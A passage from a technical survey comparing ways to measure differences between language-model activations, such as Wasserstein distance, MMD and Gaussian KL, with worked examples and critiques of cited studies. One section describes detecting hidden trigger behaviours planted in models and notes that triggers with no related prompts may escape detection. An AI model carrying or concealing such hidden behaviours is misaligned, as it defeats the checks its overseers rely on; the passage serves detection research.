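Chen and colleagues used W1 on activations to improve reinforcement learning for mathematics and code. In the usual method, a model writes several solutions to a problem, and every token in a solution receives the same credit or blame for the final answer. Their method, SHEAR, gives more weight to tokens where the activations of correct and incorrect solutions differ most.

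In a preliminary experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote eight solutions to each of 500 problems. For each span of 100 tokens, Chen and colleagues used the last-layer activations to compute the Sinkhorn distance to the nearest span from a solution with the opposite outcome. They also restarted the model 16 times from the end of each span and counted how often it reached the right answer.

When both were averaged by position in the solution, the success rate fell as the distance rose, with a rank correlation of −0.96. Most of this correlation seems to come from position, because later spans have both lower success rates and larger distances. Among spans at similar positions, the correlation was −0.055 early in the solution and −0.225 later. When the success rate changed noticeably from one span to the next, the correlation between the change in success rate and the change in distance was −0.42.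 Distance is probably related to the quality of reasoning, but much more weakly than in the averaged data.

Chen and colleagues also prove that spans after an error should be further from correct reasoning than spans before it, provided the true difference exceeds a noise bound. That bound shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ tokens and $d$ coordinates. With 100 tokens and 3,584 coordinates, this factor is 0.999, so the bound is barely lower than it would be for one token.

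The Sinkhorn bias may also affect the comparison between positions. Chen and colleagues put the bias at no more than 20.8 and call it negligible. The average distance rose from 0.67 in the first quarter of positions to 0.75 in the last, but these figures were apparently divided by the average length of the activations. If that length is below 260, the bias, divided in the same way, could be larger than the rise. The actual bias may be well below 20.8 and similar for all spans, in which case it would hardly affect the comparison.

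SHEAR raised average scores on five mathematics benchmarks by about 1.5 percentage points for each of three models, and lengthened training by 7% to 16%. To test whether W1 was responsible for the gains, Chen and colleagues replaced it with each of three alternatives in one of the models. W1 gave the highest peak accuracy, but MMD and the Chamfer distance, which is based on nearest neighbours, came close. Accuracy with cosine distance between span means levelled off at 48.4%, slightly below the usual method's 48.8%.

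Chen and colleagues conclude that the mean activation is not enough and the whole distribution matters. The experiment does not quite show this, because cosine ignores both the spread of the activations and the length of the mean. Testing an ordinary distance between means would separate these two explanations. The shortfall of 0.5 points is also small next to the variation of about 0.8 points between training runs in the main experiment. The results suggest that the choice between W1 and MMD matters little for this purpose.

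SHEAR compares solutions written by the same model, so its distances partly reflect differences in the text of those solutions. SHEAR is evidence that a Wasserstein distance can track behaviour within one model, which is easier than comparing two models.

### Real and generated activations

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model to generate activations resembling those in the middle layer of a language model. Because people can't judge such vectors by eye, the team computed the Fréchet distance between 50,000 generated and 50,000 real activations. They took one real activation per document, which avoids the dependence between tokens of the same text. As a floor for the distance, they compared real activations from the training and validation sets.

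| Comparison with real activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other real activations (floor) | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Best generator | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| Sparse autoencoder reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

Raw Fréchet distances from different models are not comparable. The distance for the 8B model's generator is 11 times that for the 1B model's, but its floor is 12 times higher, and both generators score between 2.2 and 2.5 times their floor. The larger model has twice as many coordinates, and its activations may also be on a larger scale.

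Luo and colleagues also tested the effect on behaviour by replacing the 8B model's real activations with reconstructions and measuring the increase in its prediction loss. The loss rose by 0.051 with the diffusion model's reconstructions and by 0.198 with the autoencoder's, nearly a fourfold difference, although their Fréchet distances were only 14% apart.

The two tests are not directly comparable, because the diffusion model started from pure noise in the first and from partly noised real activations in the second. Even if they were, a Fréchet distance at the floor would not guarantee a low loss. A generator could match the mean and covariance of real activations perfectly and still produce vectors that correspond to no particular text, and replacing real activations with those vectors would ruin the language model's predictions.

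### Drift from an original model

Fine-tuning a model for a new task can damage its old abilities. *AEGIS* (Singh, 2026) used a Wasserstein distance to prevent this while training PaliGemma2-3B, which answers questions about images, to control a robot. Before training, Singh recorded the mean and standard deviation of every activation coordinate at each layer on 3,000 visual questions. During training, the method computed the diagonal W2 between these statistics and the current batch's at each layer, then summed the squared distances over layers.

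Singh chose the diagonal version partly for speed, because the computing time for the full formula grows with the cube of the number of coordinates. A full covariance matrix for one layer would also have 2.1 million free entries, too many to estimate well from the roughly 4,000 tokens in a batch.

The method calculates which change to the weights would reduce the distance, without adding the distance to the training loss. If the robot training pushes a layer the opposite way, the method removes only the conflicting part of the update, which averaged 0.62% of the update's squared length. After 1,500 steps, accuracy on a separate set of visual questions was 60.2%, the same as before training. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 57.4%, and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, reduced it to 59.3%.

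This is good evidence that the method protects old abilities, but it doesn't show that a small Wasserstein distance means unchanged behaviour, because the distance was never small. The summed penalty averaged 728 and stayed between 712 and 758 throughout training, even though the model's answers to visual questions remained as accurate as before. The penalty includes the difference between two kinds of input, since the recorded statistics came from visual questions and the batches from robot scenes. The original model would presumably also have had a large penalty on robot scenes, and only the excess over that penalty would measure drift.

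## Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two activation samples is large when vectors from the same sample are more alike than vectors from different samples. A function called a kernel scores how similar two vectors are. MMD needs no covariance matrix, unlike Gaussian KL divergence, and no transport plan, unlike exact Wasserstein distance.

### Similarity within and across samples

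Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define the squared MMD between two distributions as

$$\text{MMD}^2(A,B)=\mathbb E[k(a,a')]+\mathbb E[k(b,b')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(a,b)],$$

where $k$ is the kernel, $a$ and $a'$ are independent draws from model A's distribution, and $b$ and $b'$ are independent draws from model B's. With $n$ activations from A and $m$ from B, the unbiased estimate averages the kernel over pairs of different vectors:

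$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(a_i,a_j)+\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(b_i,b_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(a_i,b_j).$$

Suppose each activation is a single number, A's are 0 and 1, and B's are 2 and 3. Let the kernel be $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$, which is 0.607 at a distance of 1, 0.135 at 2 and 0.011 at 3.

| Quantity | Population formula | Unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity within A | 0.803 | 0.607 |
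| Average similarity within B | 0.803 | 0.607 |
| Average similarity across | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Squared MMD | 1.162 | 0.769 |

The population formula treats the two points as the whole distribution. Two independent draws can then pick the same point, which has a similarity of 1 with itself, so the average similarity within A is (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4.

Many studies apply the population formula directly to their samples. This gives a biased estimate, which tends to be positive even when there is no real difference. The unbiased estimate averages zero in that case, so it can be negative. If both models had produced 0 and 1, the unbiased estimate would be −0.393.

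MMD is also the largest difference between a function's average on A's sample and its average on B's, across a certain class of smooth functions. W1 has the same form but uses a different class of functions. For MMD, the function with the largest difference is a vector's average similarity to A's sample minus its average similarity to B's. Researchers can compute this function for every activation and read the texts whose activations give the most extreme values to see where the models differ most.

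### Linear and RBF kernels

The linear kernel is the dot product, $k(x,y)=x\cdot y$. The average of $a\cdot a'$ over independent draws is $\lVert\mu_A\rVert^2$, so

$$\text{MMD}^2=\lVert\mu_A\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_B\rVert^2-2\mu_A\cdot\mu_B=\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2.$$

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* tracks drift using the distance between mean activations, which is the MMD with a linear kernel. This distance does not detect differences in spread or shape. A quadratic kernel also detects differences in variances and covariances, but Gretton and colleagues note that it cannot distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance but different tails.

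The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel, is

$$k(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the bandwidth. With this kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so enough data will reveal any difference between them.

The amount of data needed to detect a difference depends on the bandwidth. In the earlier example, A's activations form clusters at −3 and 3, and B's follow the fitted normal distribution. The Gaussian KL and the Fréchet distance are zero, but the squared MMD is 0.33 with a bandwidth of 1 and 0.04 with a bandwidth of 3. With a bandwidth of 30 it is below 0.00000001, so no realistic sample would reveal the difference.

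### Choosing the bandwidth

If the bandwidth is far too small, each vector is similar only to itself. The unbiased estimate is then close to zero and the biased one is close to $1/n+1/m$, regardless of the models' behaviour. If the bandwidth is far too large, every similarity is close to 1 and the squared MMD shrinks to about $\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2/\sigma^2$, so it measures only the difference between the means.

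*FRAMES-VQA* (2025) may have used too small a bandwidth. It used MMD to compare datasets of questions about images through one model's embeddings, with 1,000 items per dataset and a fixed bandwidth of about 0.7. If the kernel were zero for every pair of different vectors, the biased estimate would be 1/1,000 + 1/1,000, or 0.0020, for any two datasets. The reported values all lie between 0.0020 and 0.0024. About 190 pairs of near-identical vectors within one sample would produce the highest value, so the results may mostly reflect duplicates.

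The usual compromise is the median rule, which sets the bandwidth to the median distance between all pairs of vectors in the pooled sample. Definitions of the rule differ by a constant factor, so two studies that follow it may use different kernels (Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa, 2017, *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*). The rule does adapt to the number of coordinates $d$, which matters because, according to *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014), tests for a shift in the mean have little power when the bandwidth grows more slowly than $\sqrt d$. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) calculates that the rule's squared bandwidth is roughly twice the total variance, and describes this as a reasonable default.

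With 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, the median rule gives a bandwidth of about 90. Nearly every pair of vectors is about that far apart, so its similarity is close to 0.61. An RBF kernel is in principle sensitive to every difference between two distributions, but here it mostly measures the difference in their means.

Coordinates with very large values can also make the MMD less sensitive to shifts in other coordinates. A shift of 0.1 in 500 of the 4,096 coordinates gives a squared MMD of 0.00037. Adding one coordinate with a standard deviation of 1,000 raises the median distance to about 960 and reduces the squared MMD to 0.000003, even though the shift is the same. It therefore makes sense to remove or standardise such coordinates before choosing the bandwidth.

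The bandwidth also affects which MMD values can be compared. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) argues that the median rule makes MMD comparable across networks, because multiplying all activations by a constant then leaves MMD unchanged. This corrects for overall scale, but the networks may still differ in how their activations spread. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) warns that squared MMDs from different kernels are not comparable. When comparing several fine-tuned models with one base model, it seems better to set the bandwidth from the base model's activations and keep it fixed. *VANE* (2026), a study of robot control, similarly set the bandwidth from its reference data.

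Researchers can also choose the kernel that makes real differences easiest to detect. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, trained a neural network as part of the kernel, using language-model features of human- and machine-written texts. The usual training objective is the squared MMD divided by its standard deviation. When the machine texts came from several language models, the standard deviation rose sharply and detection became unreliable. Leaving the similarity among machine texts out of the objective fixed this. A learned kernel needs separate texts for training and testing, or the test may detect patterns found only in the training texts.

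### Energy distance

Energy distance is a close relative of MMD that uses ordinary distances and needs no bandwidth:

$$E(A,B)=2\,\mathbb E\lVert a-b\rVert-\mathbb E\lVert a-a'\rVert-\mathbb E\lVert b-b'\rVert.$$

In the example with A at 0 and 1 and B at 2 and 3, the average distance between a point in A and a point in B is 2, and the average distance within each sample is 0.5, counting self-pairs. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 3.

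Energy distance has the form of a squared MMD in which the similarity of two vectors is minus their distance. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2013) proves that energy distances are MMDs with kernels built from distances. Like MMD with an RBF kernel, energy distance can detect any difference between distributions with finite means. The two measures differ most clearly when samples are far apart. The squared MMD with an RBF kernel cannot exceed 2, so two tight clusters 3 bandwidths apart score 1.98 and two that are 30 bandwidths apart score 2.00. The energy distance would be ten times larger in the second case. But it is in the activations' own units, so large-valued coordinates can dominate it, as they do with Wasserstein distance.

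### Permutation tests

A permutation test provides a null baseline for MMD, just as it did for Rauba and colleagues' comparison of answers. Researchers shuffle the labels A and B among the pooled vectors and recompute the MMD many times. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles with an MMD at least as large}}{1+\text{number of shuffles}},$$

so if none of 999 shuffles reaches the real value, p is 0.001.

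The four points in the example can form two pairs in only three ways, which give unbiased estimates of 0.769, −0.124 and −0.645. The real grouping gives the highest estimate, but it would do so by chance one time in three. No test could find a significant difference with so few points, even though the samples do not overlap.

Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas (2022) explain in *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* that permutation is standard because the distribution of MMD when there is no difference has no convenient formula. The permutation test is valid at any sample size but slow, because the computation for each shuffle of the data grows with the square of the sample size. Computing the similarities once and reusing them for every shuffle saves much of the time. The test that Shekhar and colleagues propose splits the samples instead of shuffling them, but has slightly lower power.

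The test assumes that the vectors are independent, but vectors from the same text are not. Suppose one model reads two different sets of 300 prompts. Shuffling individual tokens puts tokens from every prompt into both groups, which makes the shuffled groups much more alike than two separate sets of prompts would be. The test might then show a difference between the model and itself. Shuffling whole prompts, so that all the tokens in a prompt get the same label, prevents this.

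Robotics studies have the same problem with successive video frames. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that frames from one run are too strongly correlated for MMD, and *VANE* resamples entire runs to calculate its uncertainty. *Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) studies sequences in which each observation depends on the previous one. Its bound on the MMD expected from sampling error alone grows as that dependence strengthens.

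**Paired prompts.** If both models read the same prompts, the shuffle should swap the two models' labels within each prompt independently with probability 1/2. Suppose there are 300 prompts and 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and model B's activation is always model A's plus a fixed vector with a squared length of 5. With a linear kernel, the squared MMD is 5. Shuffling all 600 vectors freely gives about 27, because the shuffled groups contain different mixtures of prompts, so the real difference appears smaller than chance. Swapping labels within prompts gives about 0.02, which makes the shift easy to detect.

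### Detecting a difference and measuring its size

A small p-value indicates that the activations differ, but the difference may be tiny. Rauba and colleagues treat the observed statistic as the size of the effect and the p-value as evidence that an effect exists.

MMD is well suited to detecting differences between distributions in high dimensions. With an RBF kernel, the biased squared MMD between two samples of $n$ independent activations from the same distribution averages at most $2/n$, regardless of the number of coordinates. In the earlier example, 500 of 4,096 coordinates shift by 0.1. With the median rule and 50,000 activations per model, that shift raises the biased MMD (the square root of the biased estimate) from about 0.004 to about 0.020 but barely changes the exact W2.

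With only 300 activations per model, a permutation test would easily detect a shift that raises the biased MMD from 0.051 to 0.055. The shift adds 0.00037 to the unbiased squared estimate, which would normally fall within about 0.0001 of zero if there were no difference. With 50,000 activations, a shift 13 times smaller would be just as easy to detect, so p-values from samples of different sizes are a poor guide to which difference is larger.

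Neither number measures how much the shift affects behaviour. Researchers should at least report the MMD with its kernel, bandwidth, sample size and null baseline, and add an uncertainty interval if the size of the MMD matters.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compared 300 instruction texts with 300 user texts inside Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using mean activations and the median rule. The MMD was about 0.61 at layer 0, peaked at about 0.91 at layer 8 and then declined. Sampling error alone would give an MMD below 0.1. Against that baseline, the two kinds of text were clearly distinguishable as groups even at layer 0, although the paper describes them as relatively indistinguishable there.

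### Detecting hallucinations with MMD

*MMD-Flagger* (Mitsuzawa and Garreau, 2025) used MMD between answers from a single model to look for hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. For each prompt, they took one answer to be checked and generated five more at each of ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. A higher temperature makes the model's choice of tokens more random. They recorded activations at the middle layer, using either the last token or the average over the answer's tokens, and computed the squared MMD between the answer being checked and the five answers at each temperature.

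They expected the MMD for a faithful answer to rise steadily with temperature, or to dip only slightly first, and the MMD for a hallucinated answer to follow a deep U shape. Their score adds the drop before the lowest point to the rise after it. They tested the method on a multilingual benchmark by measuring the chance that a hallucinated answer receives a higher score than a faithful one, which would be 0.5 for random guessing.

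| Features | Kernel | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token activation | Linear | 0.555 | 0.473 | 0.362 |
| Last-token activation | RBF | 0.452 | 0.569 | 0.500 |
| Mean activation | Linear | 0.508 | 0.567 | 0.408 |
| Mean activation | RBF | 0.446 | 0.551 | 0.500 |
| Ensemble of feature types | – | 0.624 | 0.516 | 0.754 |

The results for middle-layer activations average 0.49, no better than guessing. The two values of exactly 0.500 for Gemma could mean that every answer received the same score, perhaps because of a poorly chosen bandwidth. The ensemble, which also uses word embeddings and attention patterns, did better on two of the models. However, its score is based on how much and how abruptly the MMD varies across temperatures, so these better results are not evidence for the U shape.

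A further test on trivia questions with Mistral 7B suggests that the scoring method was at fault. The U-shape score reached only 0.521 with mean activations and 0.495 with the last token. EigenScore, which measures how widely the activations of repeated answers spread, reached 0.778 and 0.794. A method that compares the text of the answers reached 0.828. In one failure, the model wrongly named the Jesus and Mary Chain as the band behind a song. Its answers became steadily more varied as the temperature rose, so the MMD also rose steadily and the U-shape score treated the answer as faithful.

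*Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) also uses MMD within one model, to compare the activations of a prompt containing retrieved documents with those of the response.

### Comparing two models with MMD

Few studies apply MMD to the activations of two language models. Qiao and colleagues' MMD map of models, for instance, uses embeddings of the models' answers. *Hopscotch* used activations to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with copies that skip some attention blocks, before and after training a few scaling factors to compensate. Scaling reduced the MMD from the original model at all seven layers reported. It fell from 0.62 to 0.40 at layer 28 and from 0.26 to 0.11 at layer 19, but only from 0.35 to 0.34 at layer 4.

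Training the scaling factors to make the original model's own answers more likely also brought the activations closer as a side effect. This is weak evidence that MMD can be a guide to behaviour. But *Hopscotch* does not report a kernel, bandwidth or null baseline, so it is hard to say whether 0.40 is large. Behaviour also changed in ways that a single distance cannot describe. With seven blocks skipped and the rest rescaled, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 83.1% to 79.4% under lenient marking, but rose from 66.9% to 75.8% under marking that required a particular answer format.

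MMD has a longer history in distillation, which trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". *KD²M* (2025) describes a general framework for distillation by matching the distributions of the two networks' activations. An early example, *Like What You Like* (Huang and Wang, 2017), added an MMD between teacher and student activations to the training loss of image classifiers. It used samples of neurons instead of inputs, with each vector recording where in an image one neuron responded, so the student could have a different number of neurons from the teacher.

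On CIFAR-100, a standard image benchmark, the student's error rate was 25.6% when trained without the teacher. It fell to 24.3% with a linear kernel, 23.9% with an RBF kernel and 23.5% with a quadratic kernel. Matching the teacher's output probabilities instead gave an error rate of 22.2%. On the easier CIFAR-10, the quadratic kernel gave a slightly lower error rate than matching outputs, 4.39% against 4.47%.

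## Four test cases on which the measures disagree

Two models can look close on one measure and far apart on another. The reason is easier to see in small examples where the true change is known. In the examples below, each activation is a single number unless stated otherwise, and the MMD uses an RBF kernel with a bandwidth of 1.

### Equal Wasserstein distance, different changes

Suppose model A's activations are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Model B adds 1 to every activation, and model C doubles every activation. The formulas for normal distributions in *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (2025) give the KL and MMD values here:

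| Measure | A and B (shifted) | A and C (doubled) |
|---|---|---|
| W2 | 1 | 1 |
| W1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian KL from A | 0.5 | 0.318 |
| Gaussian KL to A | 0.5 | 0.807 |
| Squared MMD | 0.177 | 0.094 |
| Average paired cosine | 0.32 | 1 |

B and C are the same W2 distance from A because B's mean and C's standard deviation each differ from A's by 1. By MMD, B is further from A than C is. By Gaussian KL, which one is further depends on the direction in which the divergence is computed. With one coordinate, the cosine is 1 if two activations have the same sign and −1 otherwise. It therefore misses the doubling in C but detects the shift in B, because the shift changes the sign of the 34% of activations that lie between −1 and 0.

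The gap between the two MMD values also depends on the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 10, the squared MMD is 0.0097 for the shift and 0.0006 for the doubling, because a wide kernel responds mostly to the mean.

No measure's ranking is right in general, because an activation's effect on behaviour depends on how later layers use it. Suppose the model refuses a request whenever the activation is above 0. Then A refuses 50% of requests, B refuses 84%, and C refuses the same requests as A. If the threshold is 3 instead, A refuses 0.1%, B 2.3% and C 6.7%. So a W2 of 1 can correspond to no change in refusals or to a roughly fifty-fold increase.

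### A rare behaviour

Now suppose model B has the same activations as A on most inputs, but on a small random fraction of inputs its activations are higher by 10, which creates a cluster around 10.

| Measure | 1% of inputs change | 0.1% of inputs change |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Gaussian KL from A to B | 0.098 | 0.0022 |
| Gaussian KL from B to A | 0.156 | 0.0024 |
| Squared MMD | 0.00012 | 0.0000012 |
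| Largest paired distance | 10 | 10 |

W1 is proportional to how often the change occurs. A value of 0.1 could therefore come from a rare but larger change, or from every activation moving by 0.1, which might be harmless.

Gaussian KL falls faster. The cluster widens the single normal distribution fitted to B's activations, raising its standard deviation from 1 to 1.41 in the 1% case. The exact KL divergence from B to A, calculated without fitting normal distributions, is 0.44 nats, nearly three times the fitted value.

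Only a fraction $p$ of B's distribution differs from A's, so the MMD is $p$ times the MMD between ordinary activations and the cluster, and the squared MMD is proportional to $p^2$. If the models are run on different sets of 300 texts, the biased estimate of the squared MMD is about 0.0028 from sampling error alone, which is 24 times the squared MMD produced by a change with $p = 0.01$.

Moving the cluster of rare activations from 10 to 1,000 would multiply W1 by 100 but leave the MMD almost unchanged. *Universal Robust Regression via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2020) proves that, with a bounded kernel like this one, replacing a fraction $\epsilon$ of a sample changes the MMD by less than $2\epsilon$, however extreme the new values are.

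The remedy is to examine individual prompts or small groups before averaging. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, did this for models with hidden behaviours. They fine-tuned a clean public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then measured the paired distance between the two models on 518 other groups of ten prompts. The clean model had learned to imitate the suspect's ordinary processing but not its hidden behaviour, so a large distance suggested something unusual.

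One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The average cosine distance for a group of prompts was typically about 0.0017, with a standard deviation of 0.0004 across groups. A group of prompts that were about Harry Potter but didn't express an obsession was 6.1 standard deviations above the typical value. But if Haselhorst and colleagues had reported one average over all 518 groups, this group's excess would have raised it by only 0.3%.

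Related prompts can therefore reveal a trigger that nobody thought to test. The evaluation made this somewhat easier by deliberately including a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. The signal was also much weaker for political censorship in a DeepSeek model, where the relevant group was only 0.85 standard deviations above ordinary prompts.

If no prompt in the probe set evokes the behaviour at all, the two models in the example have identical activations and every measure is zero, including the paired ones. This is a serious problem for triggers that have no related prompts, such as a memorised string of characters. Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect their method to find such a trigger from ordinary prompts, and they warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

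Extrapolation can help with behaviours that are rare but not tied to a secret trigger. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each prompt's probability of producing an undesirable behaviour. They used the highest of these probabilities, which an average would hide, to forecast risks across up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

### Swapped responses

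Suppose model A's activation is +1 on harmless prompts and −1 on harmful ones, and model B's is the reverse. If half the prompts are harmful, both models produce equal numbers of +1s and −1s, so the Gaussian KL, Wasserstein distance and MMD are all zero. If later layers in both models cause a refusal whenever the activation is negative, A refuses the harmful prompts and B refuses the harmless ones.

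A formula from 1957 shows what the unpaired measures leave out. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, recounts how the mathematician Maurice Fréchet wrote the mean squared difference between two paired quantities as

$$(\mu_A-\mu_B)^2+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2r\sigma_A\sigma_B,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between them. Here the means are 0 and the standard deviations are 1. Matching by prompt gives $r=-1$, so the mean squared difference is 4 and the paired distance is 2. W2 uses whichever matching has the highest correlation, in this case $r=1$, and the difference disappears.

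This could matter when choosing between models. *Optimal Transportation and Alignment Between Gaussian Measures* (2025) describes an unpaired search for the small model whose activations best match a large model's. In such a search, a small model that confused two kinds of prompt could match the large model as closely as one that did not.

If both models read the same prompts, pairing their activations by prompt fixes the problem, because the cosine is then −1 on every prompt. If they read different prompts or write their own text, researchers can compare them separately on each type of prompt. On harmless prompts alone, W1 is 2 and the squared MMD is 1.73. The Gaussian KL has no finite value if the activations are exactly +1 and −1, but it is 200 nats if the activations on each type of prompt have a standard deviation of 0.1.

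Researchers who evaluate image generators have a similar problem, because a generator could produce realistic dogs when asked for cats. *Conditional Frechet Inception Distance* (Soloveitchik, Diskin and colleagues, 2021) measures the distance between distributions separately for each condition, such as a request for a cat, and averages the results. *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs* (2019) instead appends a description of the condition to each image's vector and computes one Fréchet distance.

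Appending the condition to each activation works only if the condition has enough weight. If the added second coordinate is +1 for a harmless prompt and −1 for a harmful one, the Fréchet distance between the swapped models is 2. With labels of +0.1 and −0.1, the distance is only 0.2, because changing a vector's label moves it less than changing its activation. Comparing harmless and harmful prompts separately avoids having to choose a weight, but it would still miss a swap between two prompts of the same type.

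### A direction that no later layer reads

Conversely, a change in the activations can be large on every measure but have no effect on the outputs. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) explains that LayerNorm, the normalisation step in models such as GPT-2 and Pythia, removes any component along the vector whose coordinates are all 1, then rescales what remains. So if every later block and the unembedding read the residual stream through LayerNorm, adding 1 to each of its coordinates cannot change the output.

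Suppose the activations have 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Adding 1 to every coordinate produces a Wasserstein distance of 64, a Gaussian KL of 2,048 nats and an average paired cosine of about 0.71. With a bandwidth of 90, the formula in *Multimarginal flow matching with optimal transport potentials* (2026) gives a squared MMD of about 0.27. The study of LayerNorm found that trained models' activations have almost no component in this direction on average, so such a large offset is unlikely to arise by itself.

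In other networks, the hidden activations can vary much more. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied networks with two linear layers. They could choose weights that arranged the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant without changing the outputs on the training data.

Language models also have activation directions that have little direct effect on the logits. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) describes the "dark space", which earlier work defined as the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. In GPT-2, about a dozen of the 768 directions have almost no direct effect on the logits. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found neurons that write almost exclusively to these directions.

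A direction with a weak direct effect on the logits can still affect the model's output. A large component along it makes the whole vector longer, so the final normalisation shrinks the other components. If the length doubles, logits of 5, 3 and 2 for "Paris", "Lyon" and "the" become roughly 2.5, 1.5 and 1, and the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.84 to 0.63.

Small changes to the logits can also matter if they affect the most likely tokens. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) changed the last-layer activations of ten models along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much.

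Xu explains this with the sentence "She poured the milk into the", after which "cup" and "glass" are both likely. A small change in the difference between their logits can change which word the model predicts, but the same change between two very unlikely tokens has almost no effect. The weakly amplified directions contain a large share of the difference between the leading candidates. A minority of texts accounted for a disproportionate share of the average effect, and in some models changes along these directions had a larger effect than random changes in slightly fewer than half of the texts.

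Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity in four older models did not dominate the models' behaviour. They measured each coordinate's effect on behaviour by setting it to zero and computing the KL divergence between the original and altered outputs. In one layer of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. The mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer.

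Here too, the reliable test is to add the change to a running model and measure the output KL.

### What each measure ignores

A measure is invariant to a transformation if its value stays the same when both samples are transformed. For example, doubling the activations of both A and B in the first case raises W2 from 1 to 2 but leaves the Gaussian KL at 0.5. The squared MMD falls from 0.177 to 0.133 if the bandwidth stays at 1, but remains 0.177 if the bandwidth doubles too.

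*Total Jensen divergences* (2013) shows that applying the same invertible linear map to two normal distributions does not change the KL divergence between them, even if the map stretches some directions far more than others.

It is not obvious which transformations a measure should ignore. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues for ignoring rotations and uniform scaling, but not every invertible linear map. Both that paper and the definition of invariance used by Klabunde and colleagues allow a different transformation for each model. This is a stricter requirement than ignoring only transformations shared by both models, and the difference matters when the models have different internal coordinates.

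Paired distances are the best starting point for comparing two models that share coordinates and read the same prompts, because they can reveal both rare changes and swapped responses. The largest distances and the average for each type of prompt are worth examining before the overall average. Unpaired measures are more useful when the models write their own text, or when the question is about the overall distribution.

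Among the unpaired measures, MMD is good for detecting a difference, and Wasserstein distance is good for describing its size. Gaussian KL is better for finding shifts that are small in absolute terms but large relative to the usual variation. For MMD, *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) warns that the median rule fails when the samples differ on a scale unlike that of their overall variation, which can happen when activations form tight clusters.

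In the table, "yes" means that applying the same transformation to both samples leaves the measure unchanged. Scaling means multiplying every coordinate by the same positive number.

| Measure | Shift | Rotation | Scaling | Any invertible linear map | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired distance | Yes | Yes | No, grows in proportion | No | On which inputs do the activations differ most? |
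| Average paired cosine | No | Yes | Yes | No | Do activations on the same input point the same way? |
| Gaussian KL, full covariance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Is the change large relative to normal variation? |
| Gaussian KL, variances only | Yes | No | Yes | No | The same, with too few texts to estimate covariances |
| Wasserstein distance | Yes | Yes | No, grows in proportion | No | How far has the distribution moved, in the activations' own units? |
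| MMD, RBF kernel, fixed bandwidth | Yes | Yes | No | No | Which of several fine-tuned models is furthest from the base model? |
| MMD, RBF kernel, median rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Is there a detectable difference between the distributions? |

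## Comparing models whose internal coordinates differ

Cosine similarity, Gaussian KL, Wasserstein distance and MMD cannot directly compare two models trained independently from scratch, because the models' coordinates do not correspond. The number of coordinates often differs too. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 and Gemma 2 9B has 3,584. Even when the number is the same, the coordinates need not correspond, because a model can compute exactly the same outputs in many coordinate systems.

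### A rotation that changes every activation but no output

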